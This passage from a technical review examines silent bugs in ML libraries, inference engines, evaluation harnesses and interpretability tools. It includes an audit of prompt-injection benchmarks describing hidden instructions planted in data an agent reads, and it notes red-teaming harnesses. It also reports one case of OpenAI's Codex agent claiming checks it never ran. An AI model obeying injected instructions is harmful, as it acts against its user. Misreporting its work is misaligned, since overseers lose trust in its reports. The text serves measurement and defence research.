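One of these ratings looks doubtful. The paper rates the reloading bug in the table at level 4 and attributes it to changed weights, but the printed output shows that the loss is still zero after reloading. A loss of zero means the model gives the right answer with near certainty every time, so its accuracy should have been 100%. The fault was probably in how the reloaded program computed accuracy, which would make the bug level 2. The agreement between the two raters on impact (a kappa of 0.758) would not expose a mistake like this.

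To check whether the categories matched people's experience, the researchers emailed a survey to 4,187 addresses and posted it on two Reddit forums. They got 103 responses. About 73% of respondents thought silent bugs were more problematic than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence because so few people responded, and those who had suffered from silent bugs were probably more likely to do so.

The survey is more useful as a check on the tracker. More respondents (55%) had encountered performance degradation than any other category, but it accounted for only four of the 77 bugs. Across all seven categories, the rank correlation between how often respondents had encountered a kind of bug and how often it appeared in the sample was −0.24. Seven categories are too few to draw much from the negative sign, but there's no indication that the tracker reflects what users encounter. Tambon and colleagues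 suggest that developers fix the more serious kinds faster. Another possible explanation is that users miss many bugs. One respondent wrote of a wrong parameter setting, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

### Bugs in Transformers and vLLM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*The Foundation Cracks*, 2025) studied bugs in Transformers and in vLLM, which Liu and colleagues also sampled. They started from commits, the recorded changes to a project's code, because developers fix some bugs that nobody has reported. They searched 6,204 commits from 2024 for words such as "fix" and "error" and found 1,349 candidates. They read these by hand and identified 313 bug fixes, 230 in Transformers and 83 in vLLM.

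The bugs were classified by symptom as crashes, incorrect functionality, poor performance, hangs and a small remainder. Incorrect functionality means the library runs to the end but gives wrong or unexpected results, which is close to a silent defect. It accounted for 36.5% of the bugs in Transformers and 43.4% in vLLM, compared with 56.5% and 47.0% for crashes. In one vLLM case, the text could be wrong when the maximum length was not a multiple of an internal block size.

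The causes fell into 14 categories. The largest was misuse of an API (the set of functions that one piece of code offers to another), at 32.17% in Transformers and 48.19% in vLLM. Typical mistakes were passing the wrong value, skipping a necessary check, or calling a similar but unsuitable function. The fixes were to the libraries' own code, so the mistakes were the library developers', and users could not have avoided them by reading the documentation.

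Incorrect implementation of an algorithm was the second most common cause, at 29.57% and 32.53% in the two libraries. These errors were more likely than API misuse to be silent. Across both libraries, they led to 46 cases of incorrect functionality and 42 crashes, while API misuse led to 40 cases and 65 crashes. This makes sense because a call with the wrong kind of argument often stops the program, and a wrong formula seldom does.

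Transformers has almost 7,000 tests and vLLM about 850, so Jiang and colleagues looked into why tests miss bugs, using Transformers as the example. Only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs (6.1%) made a test fail when they first entered the code. That figure probably understates the share of bugs the tests catch, because a bug that fails a test on the developer's own machine never reaches the repository and can't be in the sample.

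They then ran the tests on 139 of the Transformers bugs. For 45 of them (32.37%), no test ever called the function that contained the bug, which they call a missing test driver. For another 58 (41.73%), tests called the function but never with inputs that triggered the fault. One model's tests, for example, always ran with caching turned off, and the bug occurred only with caching on. For the remaining 36 (25.90%), tests executed every faulty line and still passed, because their checks (oracles) were too weak to detect the wrong result.

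One of those 36 could easily have affected interpretability work. In the translation model MBart, a function that resizes the vocabulary replaced a scaled embedding layer with an ordinary one, which dropped the scaling factor. The test checked the shape of the new embeddings and some simple inputs and outputs, but not whether the scaling was still there. Without the scaling, every later layer would still produce activations of the right shape.

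In both libraries, the most common kind of test, at about 40%, compared the output with a fixed expected output that a developer had written down. About a fifth of vLLM's tests compared two implementations, often using Transformers as the reference. Jiang and colleagues point out that vLLM can then inherit any error in Transformers. TransformerLens can inherit errors in the same way, because its tests also compare against Hugging Face's models.

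### Wrong output from inference engines and compilers

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, collected 90 silent errors from the issue trackers of the rival engines vLLM and SGLang, and analysed the 70 whose issues were closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked fine but scored lower on benchmarks. Of the causes, 30.6% were in the engine's own logic, 25.5% in the model definition, and 24.5% in low-level GPU routines. The remaining 19.4% were purely rounding problems, with no logical mistake in the code.

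A bug in vLLM affected Gemma 3, the model family that Gemma Scope 2 covers. Some of the model's layers should attend only to a window of recent tokens, but vLLM applied that limit to every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, dropped by nearly 30% without any warning, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. Anyone collecting Gemma 3 activations through vLLM in that period would have been studying a slightly different model. Leaving out the start-of-text token caused a separate accuracy loss with Gemma 3.

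In about half of the 70 cases, developers compared the engine with another implementation to find the cause. This is a strong reason to keep a slow, simple reference version of any model, even if nobody uses it for real work.

Some of the compiler bugs that Li and colleagues studied matter for interpretability because they make the compiler silently ignore a user's changes to a model. In one example, the user installs a rule that replaces addition with multiplication inside a model, then runs it on the number 3. The answer should be 3 × 3 = 9, but the compiled model ignores the rule and returns 3 + 3 = 6. If a compiler ignored a steering vector in the same way, a researcher would probably conclude that steering had no effect. Another bug appears only when a compiled model is called repeatedly. Over six calls, the model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but it returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5,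 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated copy of the computation.

PyTorch's developers take these bugs seriously. Of the 138 compiler issues they marked as high priority in a year, 57 involved wrong output, almost as many as involved crashes.

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied software that lets a language model use tools and act in several steps. From 32,373 issues in four projects, they identified 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way. Silent errors were the largest group. In one, OpenAI's Codex agent described a series of checks that it had never run, and only the log of its tool calls showed that the checks were missing.

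The share of silent bugs varies widely between the studies:

| Study | Sample | Label for wrong output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 313 bug fixes in two language-model libraries | Incorrect functionality | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 bugs in five inference engines | Unexpected output | 13% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 929 bugs | Silent error | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | 138 high-priority issues with PyTorch's compiler | Incorrect output | 41% |
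| Chen and colleagues | 255 agent bugs that depend on the model's response | Silent error | 42% |

Some of this variation comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues use "silent error" for internal faults, such as a converted model file that is broken but looks complete, and label wrong text separately. Some of it comes from the choice of project. In Chen and colleagues' four projects, silent errors made up 56 of 82 bugs in Codex but only 5 of 47 in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Most of LangChain's bugs were crashes.

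### Why a tracker cannot give a defect rate

These shares cover only bugs that somebody noticed. A crash interrupts a user's work and produces an error message to paste into a report, but a silent bug gets into a tracker only if a user suspects the output, rules out their own code, and writes it up.

Suppose users notice and report 90% of crash bugs but only 10% of silent ones, and the tracker shows 90 crashes and 10 silent bugs. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the number of bugs in the library:

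crashes: 90 / 0.90 = 100

silent bugs: 10 / 0.10 = 100

Crashes look nine times as common as silent bugs, when there are equally many of each.

The true number of bugs can't be inferred from reported counts without knowing what share of them developers learn about. Jiang and colleagues found 169 crashes and 120 cases of incorrect functionality. If developers had learned of 90% of the crashes and half of the silent bugs, the true numbers would be about 188 and 240. If they had learned of only 10% of the silent bugs, there would be 1,200. Nobody seems to have measured either detection rate for these libraries, and the 10% figure is only an illustration.

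There is some evidence that the bias is large. Liu and colleagues examined 102 bugs that made an engine generate wrong text. In 85 of them, the output was garbled, meaningless, repetitive, or far too long or short, so anyone reading it would have seen a problem. In the other 17, the complaint was that the text differed between settings or programs that should have matched. Inference bugs may usually produce nonsense, but a tracker would show the same pattern if users overlooked most of the errors that leave the text readable.

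The researchers' own filters add to the bias. Requiring a closed issue and a confirmed fix removes the bugs that were hardest to understand, and for this reason Gu and colleagues had to exclude 20 of their 90 silent errors from the analysis. Chen and colleagues kept only issues that had attracted enough discussion or a proposed fix. This gave them more information but favoured bugs that annoyed many people.

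The number of reports also depends on how many people use a library. A short list of silent bugs in the tracker of a small interpretability library or evaluation harness may therefore only mean that few people have looked.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody reported

Testers can estimate their detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many they find. If they find 20 of 100 planted faults, they have probably found around 20% of the real ones, provided the planted faults are about as hard to find. Tambon and colleagues describe earlier experiments that planted faults in deep-learning code. In one, a framework's unit tests were poor at catching altered parameter values. In another, some faults caused no visible error and did not change the model's accuracy.

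Those experiments measure how well tests detect faults, not how often users report them. Measuring user reports would require releasing a library with deliberate errors, which no responsible maintainer would do. Artificial faults may also be in different places from real ones. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that checks PyTorch models before training. The tool could not detect 15 of 18 real silent training errors from an earlier collection, because they were in code around the model, such as the training loop or the transfer of data between processors. An experiment that planted faults only inside the model would have made the tool look much more effective.

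The alternative is to compare two independent searches. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If one audit finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m bugs are on both lists, then the total is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one audit finds 40 bugs and a second finds 30, including 12 that the first also found. The second audit caught 12 of the first one's 40, so it seems to catch about 30% of bugs. If its 30 bugs are about 30% of the total, there are about 100 bugs. The two audits have found 58 different bugs, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

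Software engineers have used this method on code inspections, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies it to testing by large groups of outside workers. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) covers the case of two inspectors. The simple formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. If some are obvious, both audits will find them, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. More complex versions allow for these differences.

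Nobody appears to have used capture–recapture on a machine-learning library, but two studies come close by searching for bugs without relying on users. *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* (2024) used a language model to write equivalents of PyTorch functions in TensorFlow and vice versa, then looked for inputs on which the two versions disagreed. Developers confirmed 59 bugs, of which 31 gave incorrect results and 46 were previously unknown. If these were a fair sample of all the bugs in the two libraries, developers had known about only 22% of them (13 of 59).

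The bugs the tool found are probably not a fair sample. It tests strange inputs, such as infinite values, that few users would enter, so some of the unknown bugs may never have affected anyone. It also ignores differences below 0.1, which would hide many small errors. Still, 22% is the closest figure in this literature to a measured detection rate. It covers all kinds of bug, and the rate for silent bugs alone could well be lower.

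*Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026) reports another search, of PyTorch and the MindSpore framework, that found 79 bugs. Fifty-five had no similar issue in the project's tracker and had also been missed by rival tools. Of those, 18 silently altered values or gradients, and six silently changed other properties, such as a number's type. The other 24 bugs did not all necessarily have similar issues in the tracker, because a bug was also left out of the 55 if a rival tool had found it.

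Comparing a search for bugs with an issue tracker works only if the search can recognise wrong output. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no single check can detect every silent bug, because the correct result depends on the function, its inputs and how the program calls it. Li and colleagues found that five existing testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the known compiler bugs in their benchmark, and none of those that arise when the compiler first captures the model's computation. If two audits both failed to detect a certain kind of bug, the large overlap in what they did find would suggest that few bugs remained, even if there were many of that kind.

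## What issue trackers show about evaluation harnesses

An evaluation harness can get correct output from a model and still report a wrong score, because it also words the questions and marks the answers. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the issue trackers of 57 harnesses. Several of the faults they describe changed a score without an error message. Other researchers have audited tests of AI agents, including some safety tests, and a few of those audits overturned a published conclusion.

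### Complaints about 57 harnesses

Zhao and colleagues started from a community-run list of machine-learning tools and added projects found by searching GitHub for phrases such as "evaluation framework". They kept only projects with at least 500 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and some activity in the past year. The resulting 57 projects include EleutherAI's harness (LM Eval), Inspect, and specialised tools for translation, speech and robotics.

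They worked out five stages of an evaluation by reading the documentation and running some of the tools. In provisioning, the user installs the harness and sets up access to models and data. Specification connects the model, the test questions, and either the reference answers or the judge model that will score the replies. Execution runs the model, assessment scores its replies and combines the scores, and reporting presents the results.

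The trackers held 19,638 issues in early January 2026. The studies of PyTorch and Transformers kept only confirmed bugs, but this one also kept open issues, feature requests and questions. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand. They wrote instructions for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, revised them until its labels matched their own, and had it label the rest. Of all the issues, 16,560 (84.3%) were about running an evaluation, and each of these received one label for its stage and one for its cause.

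The two people agreed well on the stage (a kappa of 0.894) and less well on the cause (0.758), since a fault can have several causes. The model's agreement with their final, negotiated labels was 0.931 for the stage and 0.873 for the cause. Both of the model's figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same issues. The sample also has few examples of the rarer causes. If it resembled the full set of issues, only about 27 of its 327 relevant issues concerned code that computed a wrong result.

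| Cause | Share of issues | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unimplemented feature | 24.3% | The harness lacks something users expect |
| Documentation deficiency | 20.3% | Instructions are missing, incomplete or out of date |
| Validation gap | 17.2% | The harness accepts invalid inputs, outputs or states |
| Algorithmic error | 8.3% | The code runs but computes a wrong result |
| External dependency breakage | 7.6% | An outside library or service changed or failed |
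| Configuration error | 7.0% | A setting is missing, has a bad default or never reaches the code that needs it |
| Environment incompatibility | 5.2% | The harness assumes a particular platform, Python version or hardware |
| Architectural constraint | 3.3% | A basic design choice blocks the change a user needs |
| Interface contract mismatch | 3.0% | Two connected components expect different formats or types |
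| Resource mishandling | 2.9% | The harness misuses memory, processors or connections |

The remaining 1.3% fit none of the ten. The paper also breaks the causes down by type of harness, but the percentages in its text and chart differ, so only the overall figures are usable.

Algorithmic error is the category closest to silent mis-scoring. It accounts for 8.3% of the harness issues, or about 1,370, and 54.3% of those, roughly 740, arose in the assessment stage. Jiang and colleagues classed a much larger share of bug fixes, 38%, as incorrect functionality, but much of the difference arises because nearly half of the harness issues are requests for features or better instructions. Without those two categories, algorithmic errors make up about 15% of the rest. These figures, like those from any tracker, are not defect rates.

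Silent errors also occur outside that category. COMET, a tool that scores translations, lets users choose either softmax or sparsemax to weight the layers of its model. Two versions accepted "sparsemax" but failed to pass the setting on, so they used softmax without warning and produced scores from a different metric than the one the user had requested. Users of LM Eval and a rival harness, OpenCompass, got different scores for the same model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The two harnesses word the questions and score the answers differently, so their results can differ even if neither has a bug.

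Few harnesses would help a user notice a wrong score. Of the 57, 13 (22.8%) quantify the uncertainty in their scores, and five (8.8%) can raise an alert when a score drops between runs. Error bars would not expose most scoring bugs, because they measure how much a score varies from sample to sample, and a faulty formula can be wrong by the same amount every time. An alert would catch a bug introduced by an update, but not one present from the start.

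### Four wrong scores

One of the cases involves the metric mean_iou in Hugging Face's Evaluate library. It scores segmentation, in which a model decides what each pixel of an image shows. For one kind of object, say roads, intersection over union (IoU) is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the road pixels the model found, FP the other pixels it wrongly called road, and FN the road pixels it missed. Recall leaves out the false positives:

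recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Zhao and colleagues report that a metric labelled IoU computed recall instead, and that a user found the error by checking its output against a reference implementation. The two measures can differ substantially. For example, with 60 true positives, 40 false positives and 20 false negatives, IoU is 60/120 = 0.50 and recall is 60/80 = 0.75.

The source code of Hugging Face's *Mean IoU* (2022) has a subtler fault. Its formula for the union is correct, but the code first discards every pixel whose true label is the one the user asked it to ignore. If the user ignores the background, background pixels that the model labelled as road no longer count as false positives, and the score for roads becomes 0.75. A model that labelled the whole image as road would get a perfect 1.0. Whether this is a bug or a misused setting is arguable, since the documentation says only that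 the label "will be ignored during evaluation". Many careful users would make the same mistake after reading that description.

A second error should have been easier to spot. LM Eval gave LLaMA 3.1 8B scores near 1.0 on all the summarisation tasks in LongBench, a collection of tests with long inputs. The metric, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A score of 1.0 means the two match word for word, which almost never happens. Still, nobody caught the faulty computation until a user compared the scores with published results. Zhao and colleagues don't give the corrected scores.

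A model's score can also depend on which software runs it. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, LM Eval gave Llama 2 7B a score of 0.615 when it ran the model through vLLM and 0.070 when it used Hugging Face's library. Zhao and colleagues classify this as an interface contract mismatch, because the two setups were built on incompatible assumptions about how to split text into tokens and how to generate the answer. Someone who used only the Hugging Face library would have concluded that the model could answer hardly any trivia questions.

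Smaller gaps of this sort are harder to notice. In Hugging Face's *cannot reproduce gsm8k score with vllm* (2024), a forum thread, a user got 72.48 on a test of school mathematics, while the public leaderboard listed 68.54 for the same model. The leaderboard's staff replied that they didn't know how the two methods differed and would keep using the slower one so that models stayed comparable. That makes the ranking fairer but doesn't establish which score is right. EleutherAI's *Releases*, the change log for LM Eval, records a much larger gap, in which a change to the prompts and the code that extracts answers raised the model Orca 2's score on a set of reasoning problems from 0% to 42%.

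The fourth case concerns a safety test for bias, described in Stanford AIMS's *BBQ*. The test asks each question about people from different social groups twice, once with too little context to answer it and once with enough. When there is too little context, a model should choose an answer such as "unknown", and picking a person may reveal a stereotype. LM Eval's code for BBQ assumed that the "unknown" answers were at fixed positions in a list. When someone ran the task on a dataset with a different mix of answers, the code misclassified over 8,000 answers.

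Counting an "unknown" answer as naming a person can make a cautious model look biased, and counting a named person as "unknown" can hide a bias. Zhao and colleagues don't report bias scores from before and after the fix, so the direction of the error isn't known. The assumption was fine for the dataset the code was written for, but the code was used outside those intended conditions. It could easily have checked where the "unknown" answers were.

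In the metric, summarisation and quiz cases, people found the fault by comparing a score with one from a reference implementation, from published results or from a different way of running the model. Zhao and colleagues recommend making such comparisons (differential testing) part of the release process, along with checks that each metric satisfies rules that hold for any sound metric (metamorphic testing).

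### Attacks that never reached the agent

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or database that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. Benchmarks measure how often the agent obeys these instructions. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited one such benchmark, which it does not name, by reading the benchmark's code and comparing it with the data.

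Its scorer counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. Suppose a user asks an agent to check that some suppliers are in a database, and a hidden comment tells it to copy the suppliers' bank details as well. Both tasks need the database tool, so an agent that ignored the comment and only checked the suppliers would still count as compromised. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by what the agent had asked the tool to do, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (three runs).

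The harness also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks. It planted the hidden text only if a free-text field in the test file exactly matched one of four phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and ran the test anyway, without a warning. In those runs, the agent saw whatever the shared test environment already contained, so the published results mostly described one crude attack repeated dozens of times.

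That shared environment also lacked many of the files that the ordinary tasks referred to. The harness counted the resulting failures as legitimate work blocked by whichever defence it was testing. The rate of wrongly blocked tasks was high even with no defence switched on, which hinted at the error. Rescoring 282 ordinary runs to leave out failures of this kind lowered the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. Nobody could have found any of these faults from the saved results, because the harness kept only overall percentages.

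Shaw's results on a repaired harness contradicted two published conclusions. Llama 3.1 8B had a reported attack success rate of 62.8% (27 of 43), but on the repaired harness it opened the poisoned content in 41 of 43 attacks and never obeyed it. Gemma 4 12B, which an earlier report had described as unable to use tools properly, made valid tool calls in all ten of Shaw's simple checks.

The drop from 62.8% to zero is weaker evidence than the drop from 21.7% to 1.2%. Shaw got 21.7% and 1.2% by scoring the same behaviour in 258 runs twice, whereas the new Llama runs involved different attacks as well as a repaired harness. Zero out of 43 is also compatible with a true rate of about 8%, and nobody had tailored the attacks to the model. Shaw is careful not to call the model safe, but the paper also suggests that a good part of the field's alarming figures come from measurement errors, which an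 audit of one unnamed benchmark can't establish.

One model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, made no valid tool calls in the ten checks. An agent like that would get a perfect security score because it can't do anything, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) found the same ambiguity in AgentDojo, a well-known public benchmark for prompt injection. A low count of successful attacks can mean that the agent resisted, couldn't do the ordinary task, or never opened the poisoned item. Finishing the user's task doesn't show that an agent is safe either, because in 186 of the attacked runs the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal.

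AgentDojo can also underrate a good defence. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill's details. No defence could recover the original details, so the agent fails the task however well it resists the attack.

Other harnesses make attacks look less successful than they are. *Agentic Security* (2026) covers tools for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. When the scorer can't judge a reply because the call failed, the provider blocked it, or the model only half complied, harnesses routinely record the attempt as a failed attack. The paper confirmed this in Microsoft's PyRIT and cites public issue reports that describe several ways it happens in a widely used harness.

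The paper works out the effect on how much a "success" verdict is worth. Let η be the chance that the scorer reports success when an attack worked, and φ the chance that it does so when the attack failed. Their ratio, Λ = η/φ, measures how strongly the verdict points to a real success. If the scorer can't judge a share u₁ of the attacks that worked and u₀ of those that failed, counting them all as failures changes the ratio to

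Λ′ = Λ × (1 − u₁) / (1 − u₀)

With invented values of η = 0.9, φ = 0.1, u₁ = 0.3 and u₀ = 0.05, the ratio drops from 9 to about 6.6, and the harness reports 63% of the working attacks instead of 90%. The paper argues that u₁ will usually be larger than u₀, because providers tend to block replies in which the attack was working. If they mostly blocked failed attacks, the ratio would rise, but the harness would still never overcount successes. Reporting the unscored attempts separately avoids the problem.

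### Agents that nobody graded

The best-documented change to a published comparison comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) checked HAL's results using the published files, without running any agents.

One of HAL's tests is TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer and a grader compares the final database with the correct one. HAL ran nine models under two scaffolds, the programs that turn a model into an agent. The Tool-Calling scaffold was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist is HAL's own all-purpose agent. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader would probably infer that a general agent does much worse on a specialised job.

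The grader runs only when the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist agent often wrote a closing message and quit before either happened, so the grader never ran and HAL stored a zero. Liu matched the agents' tool calls against the stored records and found that the grader had run in 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes and 51% of the Generalist's. Liu then replayed the saved actions through the benchmark's own grader, which raised the Generalist's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43, level with the Tool-Calling agent's.

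Much of that gain came from tasks in which the agent only has to look something up. On these, the grader passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. An earlier audit that Liu cites had criticised TAU-bench for counting empty responses as successes. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, though 23 of the ungraded episodes did contain the required change. The grader applies the same lenient rule to both scaffolds, so the 13-point gap was still an error. The order of the two scaffolds changed for only one of the nine models.

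A fault in HAL's logs matters more to anyone studying agents' misconduct. The grader finds the correct final database by carrying out the right actions in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds them to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools but was shown taking all the right actions. An auditor who searched these logs for unauthorised bookings would be searching the grader's actions as well as the agent's. HAL also reported exactly double the true cost for 70 of 134 runs, because the harness counted the same call twice when its log entries were nested.

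Liu also tested the command that rescores old runs of τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. In some of these runs, the agent works alone with the customer's tools. The command identified such runs by the agent's name but failed to recognise a variant of the name in four files. It replayed the runs in those files without the customer's tools, printed a warning for each failed call, and still produced a final score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 0.99 to 0.17. Even a correct and announced fix to the grader for τ²-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

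HAL's maintainers reproduced its three errors and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks, but the stored scores were unchanged in early November 2026. Liu also had to publish a correction, because the original audit missed 73 Generalist episodes that the grader had scored. The audit had looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record.

### Tests of what a model can do

Companies and governments test whether models can do dangerous things such as breaking into computers. A scoring error in these tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

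*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests whether agents can trigger known security flaws in large programs, including V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A simple scoring rule that counts every crash gives OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 credit for 58 of the V8 flaws and Anthropic's Claude Code credit for 42. A stricter grader, which uses a language model to check whether the crash came from the intended flaw, reduces those counts to 49 and 23. The simple rule therefore inflated Codex's result by 18% and Claude Code's by 83%, and made the two look closer than they are. *SEC-bench Pro* made this comparison itself, so no published score had to change. It is less clear whether the simple rule overstates the danger, since an agent that crashes a browser through some other bug may also have found something an attacker could use.

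The opposite error occurs in scientific coding. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) corrected the tests and reference answers in a benchmark of research problems, then regraded the programs that models had already written. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview went from 6 solved problems to 19. Each problem has several steps, and a model gets credit only if it passes them all, so one wrong test can cause a correct solution to fail. The regrade also wrongly failed 18 answers that used to pass, because the correction had changed how certain functions must be called. A test of dangerous skills with the same all-or-nothing scoring could understate them just as badly.

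*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) dropped the tasks that its auditing tool flagged as faulty. The average score rose by about 13 points on DABstep, a data analysis test, and by several points on the SWE-bench software repair tests. This is weaker evidence than a regrade, because dropping any group of tasks that models usually fail will raise the average.

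Whether an audit finds a benchmark too harsh or too lenient depends a good deal on which results the auditors check. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, to separate real failures from grading mistakes and broken tasks. Because it examined only recorded failures, it could only find that a benchmark was too harsh. UTBoost, which *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) summarises, added tests to SWE-bench and exposed faulty repairs that the benchmark had accepted. Learning whether a score is too high or too low overall requires checking a random sample of both passes and failures.

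*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) classified the scorers of nine benchmarks and found that just one, ComtradeBench, checked only the form of the submission or what the agent reported about itself, not whether the answer was correct. An agent that invented trade figures in the right format could score as high as one that had looked them up. Finding this flaw in only one of the nine is reassuring, but the benchmarks were not a random sample.

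A score can be inflated even when the harness works. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed software-repair problems whose solutions had probably been in the models' training data. On medium-difficulty tasks, the success rates of the top ten entries fell by more than 20% of their original values. The grading code may have been working correctly, so the remedy is a new set of problems rather than a patch.

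### How a harness inherits errors

None of these audits rescored a test of refusal or truthfulness, so the size of any errors in those tests is unmeasured. Many researchers get such tests from shared collections. The UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute created one of the main collections, inspect_evals, which has more than 70 evaluations. These include AgentHarm, which tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, and Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

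*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the repository's maintainers check new entries. Volunteers rewrite a published evaluation for Inspect, run a leading model on it, and compare the score with the original. A difference of more than 5% calls for an investigation. Such differences are fairly common because papers leave out settings such as the temperature. Reviewers also read the logs by hand to make sure that a broken tool isn't lowering the model's score.

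Like vLLM's tests against Transformers, this comparison can't reveal a bug that was already in the original. Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations among the obstacles they met, and they warn that a popular repository could spread errors through the whole field.

The comparison is also weak when money is short. Running a large evaluation is expensive, so contributors often use a random 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 will buy. Suppose that comes to 100 questions, that the model's true score is 50%, and that the 5% limit means percentage points. The standard error of the new score is

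√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. A correct version would land within 5 points of the true score about 68% of the time. A version with a bug that lowers the score by 3 points would do so about 60% of the time, so passing the check says very little about whether a bug of that size is present. Running all the questions would help, and so would comparing the two versions answer by answer on the same saved replies, which removes the sampling noise altogether.

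## What maintainers' records show about libraries that read model activations

Model-access libraries are easier to check than evaluations. An evaluation score varies with the questions in the sample, but a model given fixed tokens computes the same activations each time, up to rounding, so a library's output can be checked against them. Nobody appears to have published a study of how often these libraries fail, as others have for PyTorch and evaluation harnesses. The evidence comes from release notes, issue labels, commit messages and debugging guides that maintainers write for their own purposes. These records often give the exact size of an error but rarely mention the research that used the faulty version.

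### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

In ordinary PyTorch code, a model's weights are easy to read, but its activations exist only temporarily while the model runs. TransformerLens makes them accessible by attaching hooks to every notable activation, according to the source code in its *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026). A hook is a point in the code where a researcher can copy or change an activation before the computation continues.

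TransformerLens' old reimplementation, HookedTransformer, was one general transformer. To load Llama or Gemma, it copied the weights from Hugging Face and set options for that family's unusual features. Somebody had to translate each new architecture by hand, and a wrong option could produce a model that ran without errors but computed something slightly different from the original.

TransformerBridge, the loader introduced in TransformerLens 3, wraps Hugging Face's code, as NNsight and nnterp do. Each architecture has an adapter that identifies which parts are attention, normalisation and so on.

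The maintainers give two reasons for the change. Larson calls adding new models the "single biggest pain point" of the old design, and the TransformerLens migration guide says any divergence from Hugging Face's version was "a latent source of bugs". Supporting more models was probably the stronger motive. Version 2 supported about 200 models, according to a developer's update on Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, while the project's current description, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, lists more than 15,000.

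HookedTransformer still works in version 3, although the maintainers have deprecated it. In May 2026, the project's tests ran 66% of the 827 statements in its main file. The rest may well be correct, and tests can miss errors in the statements they run, as Jiang and colleagues found in Transformers.

### Why folding and centring change activations but not predictions

HookedTransformer's default processing of the weights was meant to make them easier to analyse. Its main step is folding. Many models normalise an activation before each block reads it. In the version called LayerNorm, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives n(x). It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. The next operation is a weight matrix W with a bias b, so the scale and offset can move into the matrix:

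W(γ ⊙ n(x) + β) + b = W′n(x) + b′

with W′ = W·diag(γ) and b′ = Wβ + b. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.)

Suppose n(x) = (1, −1), γ = (2, 1), both offsets are zero, and W is the single row (3, 5). In the raw model, the normalised activation is (2, −1) and the output is 3 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 1. After folding, the activation is (1, −1), the row is (6, 5), and the output is 6 − 5 = 1. Folding leaves the model's output unchanged, but a probe that sums the two activation entries would return 1 in the raw model and 0 in the folded one.

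Centring subtracts the average from everything a layer writes to the residual stream, so a residual vector of (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0). LayerNorm would have subtracted that average anyway, so later layers receive the same input. But an SAE reads the residual stream directly, so it receives a different vector.

Centring works only with LayerNorm. Llama and Gemma use RMSNorm, which divides by the vector's typical size but doesn't subtract the average. TransformerLens skips centring for these models and gives a warning, which one user asked about in a 2024 issue on Llama 3 8B. The centring problem can therefore affect an SAE trained on GPT-2's residual stream but not one trained on Gemma 2's. Folding matters for both kinds of model if a probe or SAE reads the activation just after normalisation.

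The library can also centre the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last activation into a score (a logit) for each possible next token. This subtracts the same number c from every logit. The probabilities don't change, because c cancels:

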